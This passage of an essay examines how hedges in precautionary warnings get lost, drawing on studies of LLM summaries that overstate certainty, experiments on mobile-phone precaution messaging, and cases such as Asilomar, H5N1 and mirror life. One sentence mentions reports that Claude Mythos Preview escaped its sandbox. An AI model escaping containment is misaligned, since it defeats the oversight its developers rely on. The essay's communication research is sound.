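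Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full articles and collected 4,900 summaries. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the numbers and referred to a whole group, moved from the past tense to the present, or recommended an action. For example, "The drug helped 60 of 80 patients" becomes broad when a model rewrites it as "the drug helps patients". Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already contained a broad conclusion. ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the 100 abstracts included 65 with a broad conclusion, and 80 when the researchers prompted the model to avoid inaccuracies.

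The models differed widely, and the summaries by three versions of Claude were not significantly broader than the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the AI summaries of full articles with summaries experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries, but this comparison covered only OpenAI's models and DeepSeek. The definition of a broad conclusion is also strict, because it includes changes of tense, which can be harmless.

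Peters and Chin-Yee measured how widely a claim applied. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested certainty directly by asking models to rewrite 397 scientific findings as if for the *New York Times*. Depending on the model, between 40 and 75 per cent of the rewrites were either more certain or less certain than the original. Human-written news about the same findings differed in only 24 per cent of cases, but the comparison is rough because its writers worked under different conditions.

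The models differed in whether they more often raised or lowered the certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 raised it in 32 per cent of its rewrites and lowered it in 24 per cent, while Gemini 3.5 Flash raised it in 50 per cent and lowered it in about 20 per cent. GPT-5.4 raised it in 15 per cent and lowered it in 31 per cent. Readers who rely on one chatbot could therefore get a more alarming account of the same warning than those who rely on another. The developers have since released stronger models, and these results cannot show how those would behave. In this study, larger models did better in the Claude and Gemini families but not in OpenAI's.

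Another AI model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which version of each finding was more certain. Belem and colleagues compared its judgements with those of 129 people on 240 pairs of texts. The model matched the group's average judgement better than a typical participant did, but the participants agreed only weakly with one another, so the percentages are more useful for comparing models than as exact error rates.

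When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the same level of certainty, the share of news rewrites with altered certainty fell only from 64 to 42 per cent on average. The remaining changes were about equally likely to raise or lower certainty, so the instructions removed most of the bias towards confidence.

Repeated rewriting could add to the problem, for example when one AI tool summarises an article that another has written. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having models paraphrase their own output five times. Nearly all the change to scientific findings came in the first round, but the change kept growing for sentences from X-ray reports, which contain about three times as many expressions of doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 per cent of the X-ray sentences more certain after one round and 40 per cent after five. A system card's chapters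 on risk probably express doubt about as often as the X-ray reports do, although the researchers did not test one.

Researchers do not yet know why models do this. Belem and colleagues say that shorter output does not fully explain it. They suggest that models may have learned the confident style of science journalism, or that their training rewards decisive answers. For the second idea, *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding that models tend to favor helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. The prompt can also encourage this. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024) tested whether models turn correlations into causes when they write headlines, and its instructions asked for something "catchy and engaging".

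A summary can also keep the right level of doubt in every sentence and still leave out the finding that mattered. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark based on medical records, separately scores whether a model keeps a diagnosis, whether it keeps the original level of doubt, and whether it adds doubt that was not there. A similar test for summaries of system cards would also need separate scores, because a model could avoid every overstatement by omitting the uncertain results.

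### What studies of AI news measure

Researchers have analysed a great deal of news about AI, mostly to learn which risks it covers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find 36,793 descriptions of harm in 12,385 articles and sort them into seven categories. In the United States, 37 per cent of the articles covered social, economic or environmental harms, 31 per cent covered deliberate misuse, and 20 per cent covered failures and limitations of AI systems. Right-leaning American outlets covered misuse more often, in 43 per cent of their articles.

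The same researchers' *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers 27 countries and uses six different categories. Societal risks were the most common, and existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) came fifth.

These studies show that warnings about extreme dangers are a fairly small part of AI news, but do not measure how certain the coverage was. Under their method, an article warning that AI might help criminals and one reporting that it had done so would both count as coverage of misuse. GPT-4o also summarized each harm in one sentence before sorting it, so a hedge could have disappeared during the analysis without affecting the results.

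None of these studies of AI or science news compared AI labs' statements with the reports about them, so applying the research on universities to AI labs is an inference. The individual cases support it, since hedges about GPT-2, Opus 4 and Mythos disappeared at several different stages. But these cases are famous because their coverage was so dramatic, so they cannot show how often the uncertainty in an ordinary system card reaches the public.

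## Do precautions make people think the danger is real?

A news report that keeps every hedge can still alarm readers if they judge a danger more by the precautions taken against it than by the doubts reported alongside them. Researchers have tested this in experiments about mobile phones. Health authorities in several countries have recommended precautions against the radio waves from phones and the masts that serve them, called base stations, while also telling the public that they have no convincing evidence of harm.

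### The British report of 2000

In 1999 the British government set up the Independent Expert Group on Mobile Phones, under Sir William Stewart, to assess whether phones and base stations were harmful. The group's report, *Mobile Phones and Health* (2000), concluded that, on the balance of evidence, radiation within the official limits did not harm the general population. But the group had also seen signs of biological effects below those limits, which might or might not matter for health. It said it was "not possible at present to say" that exposure was totally without potential harm, and it recommended a precautionary approach until better evidence arrived. Anthropic's "cannot clearly rule out" in the Opus 4 card is the same kind of statement.

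The group was most specific about children. It wrote that "if there are currently unrecognised adverse health effects", children might be more vulnerable because their nervous systems are still developing, their heads absorb more energy and they face a longer lifetime of exposure. It therefore wanted to discourage children from making non-essential calls. The clearest danger in the report was using a phone while driving, which substantially increased the risk of an accident. Hands-free phones seemed to be no safer.

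Reports of the warning about children did not always keep its "if". *Mobile warning* (2000), in the teachers' magazine Tes, said that children should avoid mobile phones "because of the risk to their health", which presents a possible risk as an existing one. The Independent's *Mobile phones 'may be a risk to children's health'* kept "may" in the headline, and the article mentioned that the group had found no conclusive evidence of harm. A day later, the same newspaper's *'Final' mobile phones risk inquiry to be launched* (Connor, 2000) quoted the warning with its "if" and added that driving was the greatest proven risk. The Irish Times' *Mobile phone research to get boost* gave both the balance of evidence and the advice on precaution in one sentence.

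Press reports could also drop the conditions attached to a reassurance. BBC News' *Child mobile phone warning* (2000), published the day before the report, recalled that, according to earlier leaks, the report would give phones a "clean bill of health", and that this had reportedly angered members of the group. The press had therefore presented the same report first as an all-clear and then as a warning.

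As with the AI labs, Stewart's spoken remarks went further than the written report. Connor wrote that Stewart would not let his grandchildren, aged two and four, use mobile phones. CBS News' *Warning On Kids And Cell Phones* opened with Stewart's view that children should not use them until scientists knew more, and only later quoted the report's milder recommendation about non-essential calls.

The sociologist Adam Burgess thought British coverage favoured precaution. In *Cellular Phones, Public Fears, and a Culture of Precaution*, he writes that no British news source covered an official Dutch report that found no evidence of a hazard and no need to limit children's use of mobile phones. That is hard to prove, but if he is right, British readers heard about the authorities that took precautions but not about one that saw no need for them.

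### "Possibly carcinogenic"

On 31 May 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified this type of radiation as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" because wireless phone use was associated with an increased risk of glioma, a malignant brain cancer (IARC, 2011). The agency uses this category, Group 2B, when it considers a causal link credible but cannot confidently rule out chance, bias or some other factor. The categories show how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how many people it would harm.

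Scientific American's *Radiation from Cell Phones Flagged as "Possibly"--Not Probably--Carcinogenic* emphasised the hedge in its headline, and reported that the agency considered the evidence "limited" for two kinds of tumour and "inadequate" for others. Morocco World News' *World Health Organization* (2011) was a news agency story whose headline continued "Cell phone use may cause cancer". That is a fair everyday wording of the classification, but it doesn't show how limited the evidence was.

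CNN's headline, "Cell phone use can increase possible cancer risk", kept the word "possible" but moved it. The agency was unsure whether phones increased the risk at all, but the headline said they could. The same day, Connolly (2011), in *Weasel Words at the WHO*, quoted the headline as an example of people making something out of "what might as well be nothing". This resembles a hype dismissal, because Connolly took the agency's careful wording as a sign that there was little behind it.

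Journalists also tried to explain the category by naming other things in it. Engadget's *Cellphones are dangerous / not dangerous* (2011) listed the pesticide DDT and car exhaust, while a Reuters story in Arab News (2011) listed lead, chloroform and coffee. A reader who thinks of DDT will imagine a much greater danger than one who thinks of coffee, but neither comparison shows how large the risk from phones is.

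Engadget's full headline also said that the WHO had changed its mind. According to Fox Business' *WHO Says Cell Phone Use 'Possibly Carcinogenic'*, the WHO had previously said there was no established evidence of a link. That earlier statement didn't rule out limited evidence, so the change was smaller than the headline suggests.

### Reassurance or alarm?

Officials often hope that precautions will calm people. After the Stewart report, the British Department of Health issued a leaflet advising people to keep calls short, limit non-essential calls by under-16s and consider how much energy a handset transmits to the body. Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues write in *Precautionary Advice about Mobile Phones* that a key motive for the leaflet was to reduce public concern. On this view, people who see an authority taking care will trust it more and so feel less threatened.

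The opposite prediction is that people take a precaution as a sign that there may be a real danger, because they assume nobody would bother to protect them from something harmless. Burgess compared this to the belief that there is no smoke without fire.

British surveys gave some support to the second prediction. *Public responses to precautionary information from the department of health (UK)* (Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues, 2007) reports a national survey of 1,742 people. Only about 15 per cent had come across the leaflet on phones, and those who knew of the government's leaflets were generally more concerned. But people who were already worried may have been more likely to notice or remember a leaflet. In the later study, Barnett and colleagues showed the advice to 173 people, and between 50 and 60 per cent said that each piece of it increased their concern. These people had answered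 advertisements for the study, and there was no comparison group that had not seen the advice. An experiment can provide a comparison by giving similar people different texts.

### The experiments of Wiedemann and Schütz

*The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) reports two experiments at the University of Innsbruck in Austria on whether telling people about precautions changes how risky they think something is. Wiedemann and Schütz knew of no earlier study that had tested this.

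In the first experiment, 246 students and employees each read one of eight short texts. All the texts mentioned a widespread debate about the risks of "electrosmog", a popular name for radiation from sources such as phones and base stations. They also reported that an international commission considered the existing limits adequate. A quarter of the versions stopped there, and the others added one of three precautions:

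- The commission nevertheless recommended keeping exposure from phones as low as possible.
- Many local communities wanted to keep base stations away from places such as schools and hospitals.
- Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend long periods.

Half of the versions in each group also included a sentence saying that some scientists saw "substantial uncertainties" about whether current protection was sufficient. This 4 by 2 design, with four versions of the precaution, each with or without the sentence about doubt, let Wiedemann and Schütz measure the effects of precaution and doubt separately.

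Participants then rated how threatened they felt by electrosmog, from 1 to 7. Those who had read about a precaution felt more threatened on average than those who had not (*p* = 0.009, meaning chance alone would produce differences this large in fewer than one in a hundred experiments). The three precautions had similar effects, although the result for keeping exposure low was only borderline when Wiedemann and Schütz tested it separately. Before reading the texts, the groups had given similar ratings to six other risks, including smoking and nuclear power, so the difference probably didn't arise because one group contained more anxious people.

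The sentence about scientific doubt made no detectable difference (*p* = 0.39), whether or not the text also mentioned a precaution. Wiedemann and Schütz found this surprising, because scientific doubt is the reason for taking a precaution. They suggested that the sentence may have been too weak. Another possible reason is that every version already mentioned a debate about the risks, so even participants who never saw the sentence had grounds to suspect that scientists disagreed.

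The second experiment, with 84 people, tested a different precaution, in which local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where base stations went. This precaution did not significantly change how threatened people felt, though the average was again higher. It did lower their trust that the authorities were protecting public health (*p* = 0.02), the opposite of what the reassurance theory predicts. The sentence about doubt again had no significant effect.

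The effects were not large. In the first experiment, the precautions accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in how threatened people felt. Most participants were young, and "electrosmog" is a more worrying word than "radio waves". Wiedemann and Schütz wanted further experiments before anyone drew practical conclusions.

### Later studies found weaker effects

In *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (2013), Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues repeated the test in nine countries with several types of precaution and more than one way of presenting them. The results differed between countries. They gave only partial support to the idea that precautions increase perceived risk, and none to the idea that precautions reduce concern.

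*A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2020) covers 27 studies, most of them experiments. In its combined results, telling people about precautions raised perceived risk by 0.16 standard deviations for phones and 0.17 for base stations. That is roughly a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale where answers typically have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The margins of error exclude zero, so the effect is real, but few people would notice a change of that size in themselves.

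Such a small rise in perceived risk may have few consequences. In *The Public's Reactions to Precaution*, Böhmert (2018) found that precautionary advice neither made people anxious nor caused them to report symptoms when they wrongly believed that a wireless antenna was transmitting near them. Böhmert concluded that the rise was too small to have further effects, but left open whether this would be true of other risks.

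The most recent large study tested advice about 5G mobile networks. Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2025), in *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, surveyed 727 people in Germany and 721 in Greece. Everyone read that there was no evidence of harm below the legal limits but some scientific uncertainty remained. About half also read six tips for reducing their exposure, such as keeping calls short. The table gives the average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

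| Question | Germany, basic text | Germany, with tips | Greece, basic text | Greece, with tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How worried are you? | 2.61 | 2.77 | 3.85 | 3.97 |
| How dangerous is it if you take no precautions? | 3.21 | 3.56 | 4.40 | 4.64 |
| How dangerous is it if you take precautions? | 2.61 | 2.67 | 3.27 | 3.44 |
| How much do you trust radiation protection bodies? | 4.57 | 4.73 | 4.04 | 4.23 |

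In the main analysis, the only statistically significant difference was the rise from 3.21 to 3.56 in Germany. All six averages for worry and danger were higher among people who had read the tips, which is consistent with a small effect. But the same people answered all three questions, so these are not six independent pieces of evidence. Trust did not fall in either country.

Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues think the type of precaution may explain why their results were weaker than those from 2005. Wiedemann and Schütz had described measures that mostly depended on governments or other authorities, whereas the tips were things people could do themselves. People who read the tips felt more able to control their exposure, which may have offset some of the alarm. The researchers also mention that they avoided the word "electrosmog", and that people may have become less easily worried about phone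 radiation over the years. The study did not test these explanations against one another.

### Does explaining the reason help?

AI labs usually explain why they are taking a precaution, but the phone studies offer little evidence that a good explanation prevents alarm. Barnett and colleagues told some of their 173 participants that the government was taking precautions because of scientific uncertainty, and told others that it was because of public concern. The reason given made no significant difference to participants' answers, though with so few people the study could have missed a small effect.

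In one of Böhmert's experiments, some participants read that the advice was only meant to give worried people a way to reduce their exposure. This did not lower perceived risk. However, as Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues point out, the advice had not generally raised perceived risk in that experiment, so the explanation had little to correct. Other participants read why the precautions worked and rated phones as more dangerous for anyone who didn't take them. This explanation could easily have that effect, since people who learn that a measure greatly reduces their exposure also learn how much exposure they have without it.

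### What this suggests about AI warnings

The phone experiments suggest that a lab's decision to withhold a model may influence readers more than the doubt the lab expresses alongside it. This applies a finding about phones to AI, where there are reasons to think the effect could be stronger or weaker.

The effect could be stronger for AI because most readers can do nothing about a withheld model. Withholding a model is more like Switzerland's stricter limits than a tip to keep calls short, and it doesn't make people feel more in control. News reports also tend to put the decision in the headline and the doubt further down, whereas participants in the experiments read both within a few sentences. But the effect could also be weaker, because people hold phones against their own heads and may feel more personally threatened by phone radiation than by a model they will never use. Many people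 also suspect AI labs of seeking publicity, and may see a restricted release as a sales technique rather than a sign of danger.

The finding about scientific doubt is especially hard to apply to AI labs. The extra sentence in the 2005 experiments cast doubt on whether people were safe, whereas OpenAI cast doubt on the danger when it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Doubt about the danger might reduce worry rather than increase it, and Wiedemann and Schütz didn't test it. The doubt in their experiments also came from unnamed scientists who disagreed with an official body. Readers might pay more attention when the organisation taking the precaution admits that it is unsure.

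People who feel slightly more threatened after learning of a precaution aren't necessarily making a mistake either, since a restriction can be some evidence of danger, but they would be wrong to treat the danger as established. The phone studies can't show how many people did that, because participants reported how threatened they felt or how dangerous they thought the radiation was, not whether they believed scientists had proved it harmful.

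If the effect carries over to AI, it would begin with the lab's own announcement, before any journalist shortened it. Readers of the original statement might then feel some of the alarm that people blame on headlines.

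## How were scientists' precautionary statements reported in other new technologies?

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it cited biotechnology as a field that had long debated what researchers should publish. Biologists had asked their colleagues to pause risky experiments as early as 1974, and scientists have since issued warnings about nanotechnology, bird flu and mirror life. Most of these scientists had no product to sell, so their cases help separate the problems AI labs create from those any uncertain warning can face. All four cases are famous, partly because they caused arguments, so they can't show how news outlets usually treat scientific caution.

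### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually copied the result, called recombinant DNA, inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to combine bacterial genes with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that he put off the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli* after other scientists objected. Fredrickson ran the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, from 1975 to 1981, so he was writing partly about his own decisions.

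In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published a one-page letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The letter stated that the concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", because few data existed. Berg and colleagues admitted that a pause would delay or even end some worthwhile research. They said it would become unnecessary once the hazards were better evaluated or there were adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading, whereas OpenAI set no such condition for GPT-2.

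Science News' *Geneticists and Gene Transplants* (1974) called the letter "A Historic Call for a Ban on Research", though the letter asked for only a voluntary delay to two kinds of experiment. The version printed in *Nature* was missing a word, so it seemed to ban the work that Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, had been doing for years. Anderson wrote to the journal at once, wishing that the scientists had presented their statement "less pompously".

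In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether the pause should end. The organisers invited 16 journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over. Fredrickson describes their reports as "generally laudatory, respectful". A year later, *The Genetic Engineers Still Await Guidlines* (Powledge, 1976) was still measured in describing the "severe and cumbersome" restrictions that the scientists had accepted. The reporters at Asilomar heard more than three days of technical argument before they published, while those under OpenAI's GPT-2 embargo got an email and a deadline. Hearing the argument probably made the Asilomar articles more accurate, although their praise is not evidence of accuracy, and the organisers had chosen who could attend.

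Some scientists thought the exercise was overblown. James Watson, who had signed the letter, called at Asilomar for an end to the pause. He later described it as "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. Anderson said the participants were considering "hazards that were not even known to exist". Berg and colleagues had said much the same in their letter, but they and Anderson disagreed about whether an unknown hazard justified a delay.

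On the last morning, the participants voted to resume most of the work with safeguards matched to the estimated hazard. Only four or five people opposed the final statement. One proposed safeguard was to use weakened microbes that could not survive outside a laboratory. The next day, a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

The tone changed in 1976, when Harvard planned a special laboratory for this research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* recounts a Boston Phoenix report that several Harvard officials were "convinced that some microorganisms will escape". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard and had once proposed turning its main yard into a car park, called a public hearing. Cambridge Day quotes him as saying a leak might involve "contamination, infections, something that could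 crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". The monster is easier to remember than the realistic dangers he named first. GBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) recounts that he complained at the hearing that some people thought the Frankenstein remarks were a joke, and explained that they were "my way of describing what happens" when scientists combine genes in a new way.

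In MIT's film *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci also tells Harvard's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", apparently meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were not experts. The same demand would apply to many system cards.

National headlines were more dramatic than the articles below them, as they later were with AI. Time's April 1977 cover story, *Doomsday*, calls the public's fears "often farfetched" in its opening paragraph and later mentions exploring "the risks, if any". The Los Angeles Times' *A New Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (1976) has a subheading about the "extraordinary steps" biologists had taken to reduce the risk. A local newspaper in Ann Arbor, where the University of Michigan was debating the research, ran the headline *Two Ways To End The World* above an article that said only that the work "could potentially" do so.

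These memorable examples may not be typical. Peterson's thesis analysed the biotechnology articles in three American news magazines from 1973 to 1994, using 22 questions about each article's length, topics, sources and claims of benefit or harm. Scientific and medical topics dominated. But the analysis covers many years after the Cambridge dispute, so coverage in 1976 and 1977 could still have been much more alarming than average.

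The dispute in Cambridge held up research at Harvard and MIT for seven months while a committee of residents studied the question, according to The Economist's *One city's concern*. In February 1977 the city council let the work go ahead under the committee's safety rules. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban had failed.

At a meeting in 1977, scientists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen, and at the end of 1978 the authorities substantially relaxed the rules. By 1991, Fredrickson wrote, none of the imagined hazards had appeared. But he argued that this should not count against the scientists at Asilomar, who had to decide without knowing it. The same reasoning applies to GPT-2, but the biologists have a better defence than OpenAI because they had said in advance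 what kind of evidence they were waiting for and had some of it within about three years.

### Grey goo and nanoparticles

Nanotechnology is the making of materials and devices on a scale of billionths of a metre. In 2003 the British press reported that Prince Charles was afraid of "grey goo", an imagined disaster in which tiny self-copying machines consume everything on Earth. Charles later wrote that his "first gentle attempt" to draw attention to nanotechnology had produced headlines such as "Prince fears grey goo nightmare". He said he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe that such machines would devour the planet.

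That summer the British government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) uses the plural because the technologies have little in common except their tiny size. The plural is a hedge about scope, since a danger from loose particles, which people might breathe in, need not apply to a thin coating fixed to a surface. The singular "nanotechnology" makes it easy to forget this difference.

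The academies expected many benefits from nanotechnologies, and their most urgent concern was nanoparticles. A short summary published the next day, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), calls for immediate research into the particles' effects on health and the environment and describes them as "one small area of nanotechnologies". Like Berg and colleagues, the academies asked for evidence on a possible hazard and did not claim to have found a disaster.

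A member of the academies' working group complained in Physics World that hardly a week passed without "another scare story" or news of a breakthrough with great economic potential. The same magazine's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) called visions of grey goo "probably wide of the mark". Even the ETC Group, which sought a moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles, dismissed grey goo as a "red herring", according to Times Higher Education's *Renewed calls for assessment of nanotechnology risks*. The group based its case for a moratorium on how few studies had examined whether the particles were toxic. But it also warned that combining nanotechnology with biology raised "the spectre of 'green goo'".

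So the academies and their critics were mostly worried about the same thing, but the best-known headlines were about something else. This failure is different from losing a "may", because a reader could know that grey goo was speculative and still not know that scientists wanted tests on nanoparticles. Debunking the headline would not have helped, and might have left the reader thinking that there was nothing to worry about. The reports that linked the restriction of Claude Mythos Preview to its sandbox escape had a similar effect, because they drew attention to a danger that was not Anthropic's main reason for the restriction.

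Readers also disagreed about whether the academies had sounded an alarm. Corporate Watch (2004), a group critical of big business, said that the report was "far from giving nanotech the all clear" and supported those who had raised concerns. ETC Group's *UK Report* (2004) called the academies' report a good start, and quoted a trade union spokesman who thought that "dollar signs" had hidden the warning signs. The Royal Society's summary puts the benefits first. The report found both promise and serious gaps in knowledge, so all of these readings are defensible.

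The academies recommended regulation to control people's exposure to nanoparticles, but they could not impose it. Five years later, *A beacon or just a landmark* (2009), from a British group called the Responsible Nano Forum, collected reflections on what had followed, some by people who had worked on the report. Nobody has built a machine that could produce grey goo, but the evidence on nanoparticles is more worrying. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of carbon nanotube as "possibly carcinogenic", the category it had already given to phone radiation, but found too little evidence to classify the other types.

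### The bird flu experiments

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that rarely infects people. By 2011 about 59 per cent of people with confirmed infections had died, though this figure leaves out any undiagnosed mild cases. That year two teams altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread in people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo.

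The precautionary statement came from the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In December 2011 it recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the two papers without details that could help someone make such a virus. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) said the work showed that H5N1 had greater potential than previously believed to become transmissible among mammals, "including perhaps humans".

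Much of the coverage was more frightening. Garrett (2011) used the term "super-flu" in *Guest Post*. *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, from the specialist news service CIDRAP, said that the new strains were "reported to be lethal as well as easily transmissible in ferrets" and described a fear that they could kill millions of people if they escaped. An ABC News headline said that the virus "could kill hundreds of millions".

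The journalists had not invented these descriptions. In *Science versus Spin*, Sandman (2012), a risk communication consultant who had advised government agencies about influenza, compared Fouchier's public remarks before and after February 2012. The table lists the main changes he found.

| Subject | September 2011 to January 2012 | February to April 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread between ferrets | Fouchier: "as efficiently transmitted as the seasonal virus" | Fouchier: "this virus spreads poorly" |
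| Effect on ferrets infected through the air | *New Scientist* reported that it killed them, and Fouchier did not publicly correct this | Fouchier: no severe disease in any of seven animals |
| Danger of the altered virus | Fouchier: "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" | Fouchier: "far-fetched" to infer that it would spread like wildfire in people |
| Death rate in people | Fouchier's institution: 60 per cent of infected people had died | Fouchier: "no doubt" that the true rate is not 60 per cent |

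Fouchier's institution, the Erasmus Medical Center, went further still in a Q&A page on its website, which began by stating that bird flu "spreads more easily among humans than previously thought", although the experiments had used only ferrets. The Dutch version says that the virus *can* come to spread more easily among people, so the English version lost a hedge, although Sandman's wife, Jody Lanard, checked the Dutch and concluded that this was not a translation error. Lanard wrote to the institution in January to suggest a correction and received no answer.

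From February 2012, Fouchier blamed the press for exaggerating. He said he had always reported that ferrets infected through the air did not die, and that the deaths came after researchers put the virus directly into the animals' airways. MDedge's *New details further blunt H5N1 flu danger* presented his explanation as new information. That is more favorable to him than calling it a reversal, but it conflicts with his claim that nothing had changed.

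It is hard to settle who was right, because no recording exists of Fouchier's first talk, in Malta in September 2011, and the public cannot read his original manuscript. The evidence against him is strong on how easily the virus spread. A conference newspaper and *New Scientist* both quoted him from Malta, and *Science* reported that he had made similar statements to its own journalist in November. The evidence is more indirect on whether the virus killed ferrets through the air. But Sandman quotes Michael Imperiale, an NSABB member who had read the manuscript, as saying, "We were led to believe by the paper that aerosol transmission is also lethal."

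Sandman suspects that Fouchier first wanted attention and later wanted permission to publish, though he says openly that he is inferring these goals. His wider complaint is that, on both sides, he could nearly always use an expert's view on publishing the papers to predict that expert's answers to three unrelated questions: whether ferrets are a good guide to human flu, how many mild human cases went unnoticed, and whether a flu strain that reappeared in 1977 had escaped from a laboratory. He based this judgement on reading the debate and did not count the answers, but it is a useful warning for reporters who quote one expert from each side and assume that the truth lies between them.

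In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers declared a 60-day pause in this research. *Laboratory created A H5N1 viruses transmissible between ferrets* (2012), a risk assessment by Europe's disease agency, ECDC, noted the public's surprise that scientists seemed to be trying to create dangerous viruses, and said this had not been the scientists' main objective.

The NSABB met again in March to consider revised papers and unpublished data. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, but that the vote on Fouchier's was 12 to 6. The majority thought that Fouchier's altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority thought that they appeared to be as dangerous as the natural virus. All 18 experts had read the paper and talked to its author, yet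 they disagreed about its central finding. Because the board published the vote and both sides' reasons, journalists could convey this doubt in a headline by citing the vote.

*Science* published Fouchier's paper in June. Around the same time, after nine months of argument, the Erasmus Medical Center rewrote its web page to say that the risk of an H5N1 pandemic "cannot be ruled out". AI labs tend to use this kind of wording from the start.

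### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the reversed forms. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, so it could cause deadly infections and spread widely in the environment. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

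This recommendation is firmer than the one in Berg's letter, but it is also conditional, and the condition is easy to omit. *The story of mirror life* (2025), a feature article, gives the conclusion as "mirror bacteria and other mirror organisms should not be created", which sounds like a permanent ban. The article does preserve the uncertainty about timing. It reports estimates of 10 to 50 years before anyone could make mirror life, and quotes Jack Szostak, one of the 38 scientists, as asking "who knows?" how soon it could happen if only a few of the steps turn out to be hard.

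The first reports were fairly careful. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* keeps "could" and attributes the warning to scientists. The line below the headline is less careful, saying that scientists could create mirror versions of natural *molecules*, "with devastating consequences for life on Earth". The scientists were worried about organisms that can multiply, which a molecule in a test tube cannot do. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, gives both the uncertainty and the recommendation in no more room than a danger claim would have taken: the risks "are uncertain" but "it is best not to find out".

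The best argument for warning now about something up to 50 years away is that stopping is easier before companies and careers depend on the work. The obvious objection is that such a warning is premature. Neither side can point to a failed prediction. The 38 scientists published a technical report of about 300 pages so that others could check their reasoning, and organisers planned meetings in Manchester and Singapore to scrutinise it. Experiments can test parts of the argument, such as how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, but nobody can test the whole claim directly without making the organism.

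### How do these cases compare with AI?

| Case | Did those giving the warning sell the product? | Could outsiders test the claim? | Who could give a second opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | No, though some universities sought patents | Yes, in other laboratories | An NIH committee and, in Cambridge, a residents' committee |
| Nanoparticles | No | Yes, by testing existing particles | Two national academies |
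| H5N1 | No, but the researchers wanted to publish | Hardly, before publication | The NSABB |
| Mirror life | No | Only in part | Other scientists, at meetings called for the purpose |
| AI models | Yes | Only with access to the model | Government institutes and independent evaluators, usually with the lab's cooperation |

The commercial difference between AI labs and these scientists is real but smaller than it looks. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* reports that by 1977 Stanford and the University of California had applied for patents, General Electric held three, and molecular biologists were giving briefings on Wall Street. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) notes that company representatives also attended Asilomar. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces both the fear and the commercial excitement to experiments planned in Berg's laboratory.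 The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that the institute and its staff received no funding related to the research.

The 1974 letter differs from most AI warnings because the people who signed it made a sacrifice. They asked themselves and their rivals to stop doing valuable work. Anthropic also gave up some sales when it restricted Mythos Preview, but it kept using the model and supplied it to large companies. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the letter in this respect.

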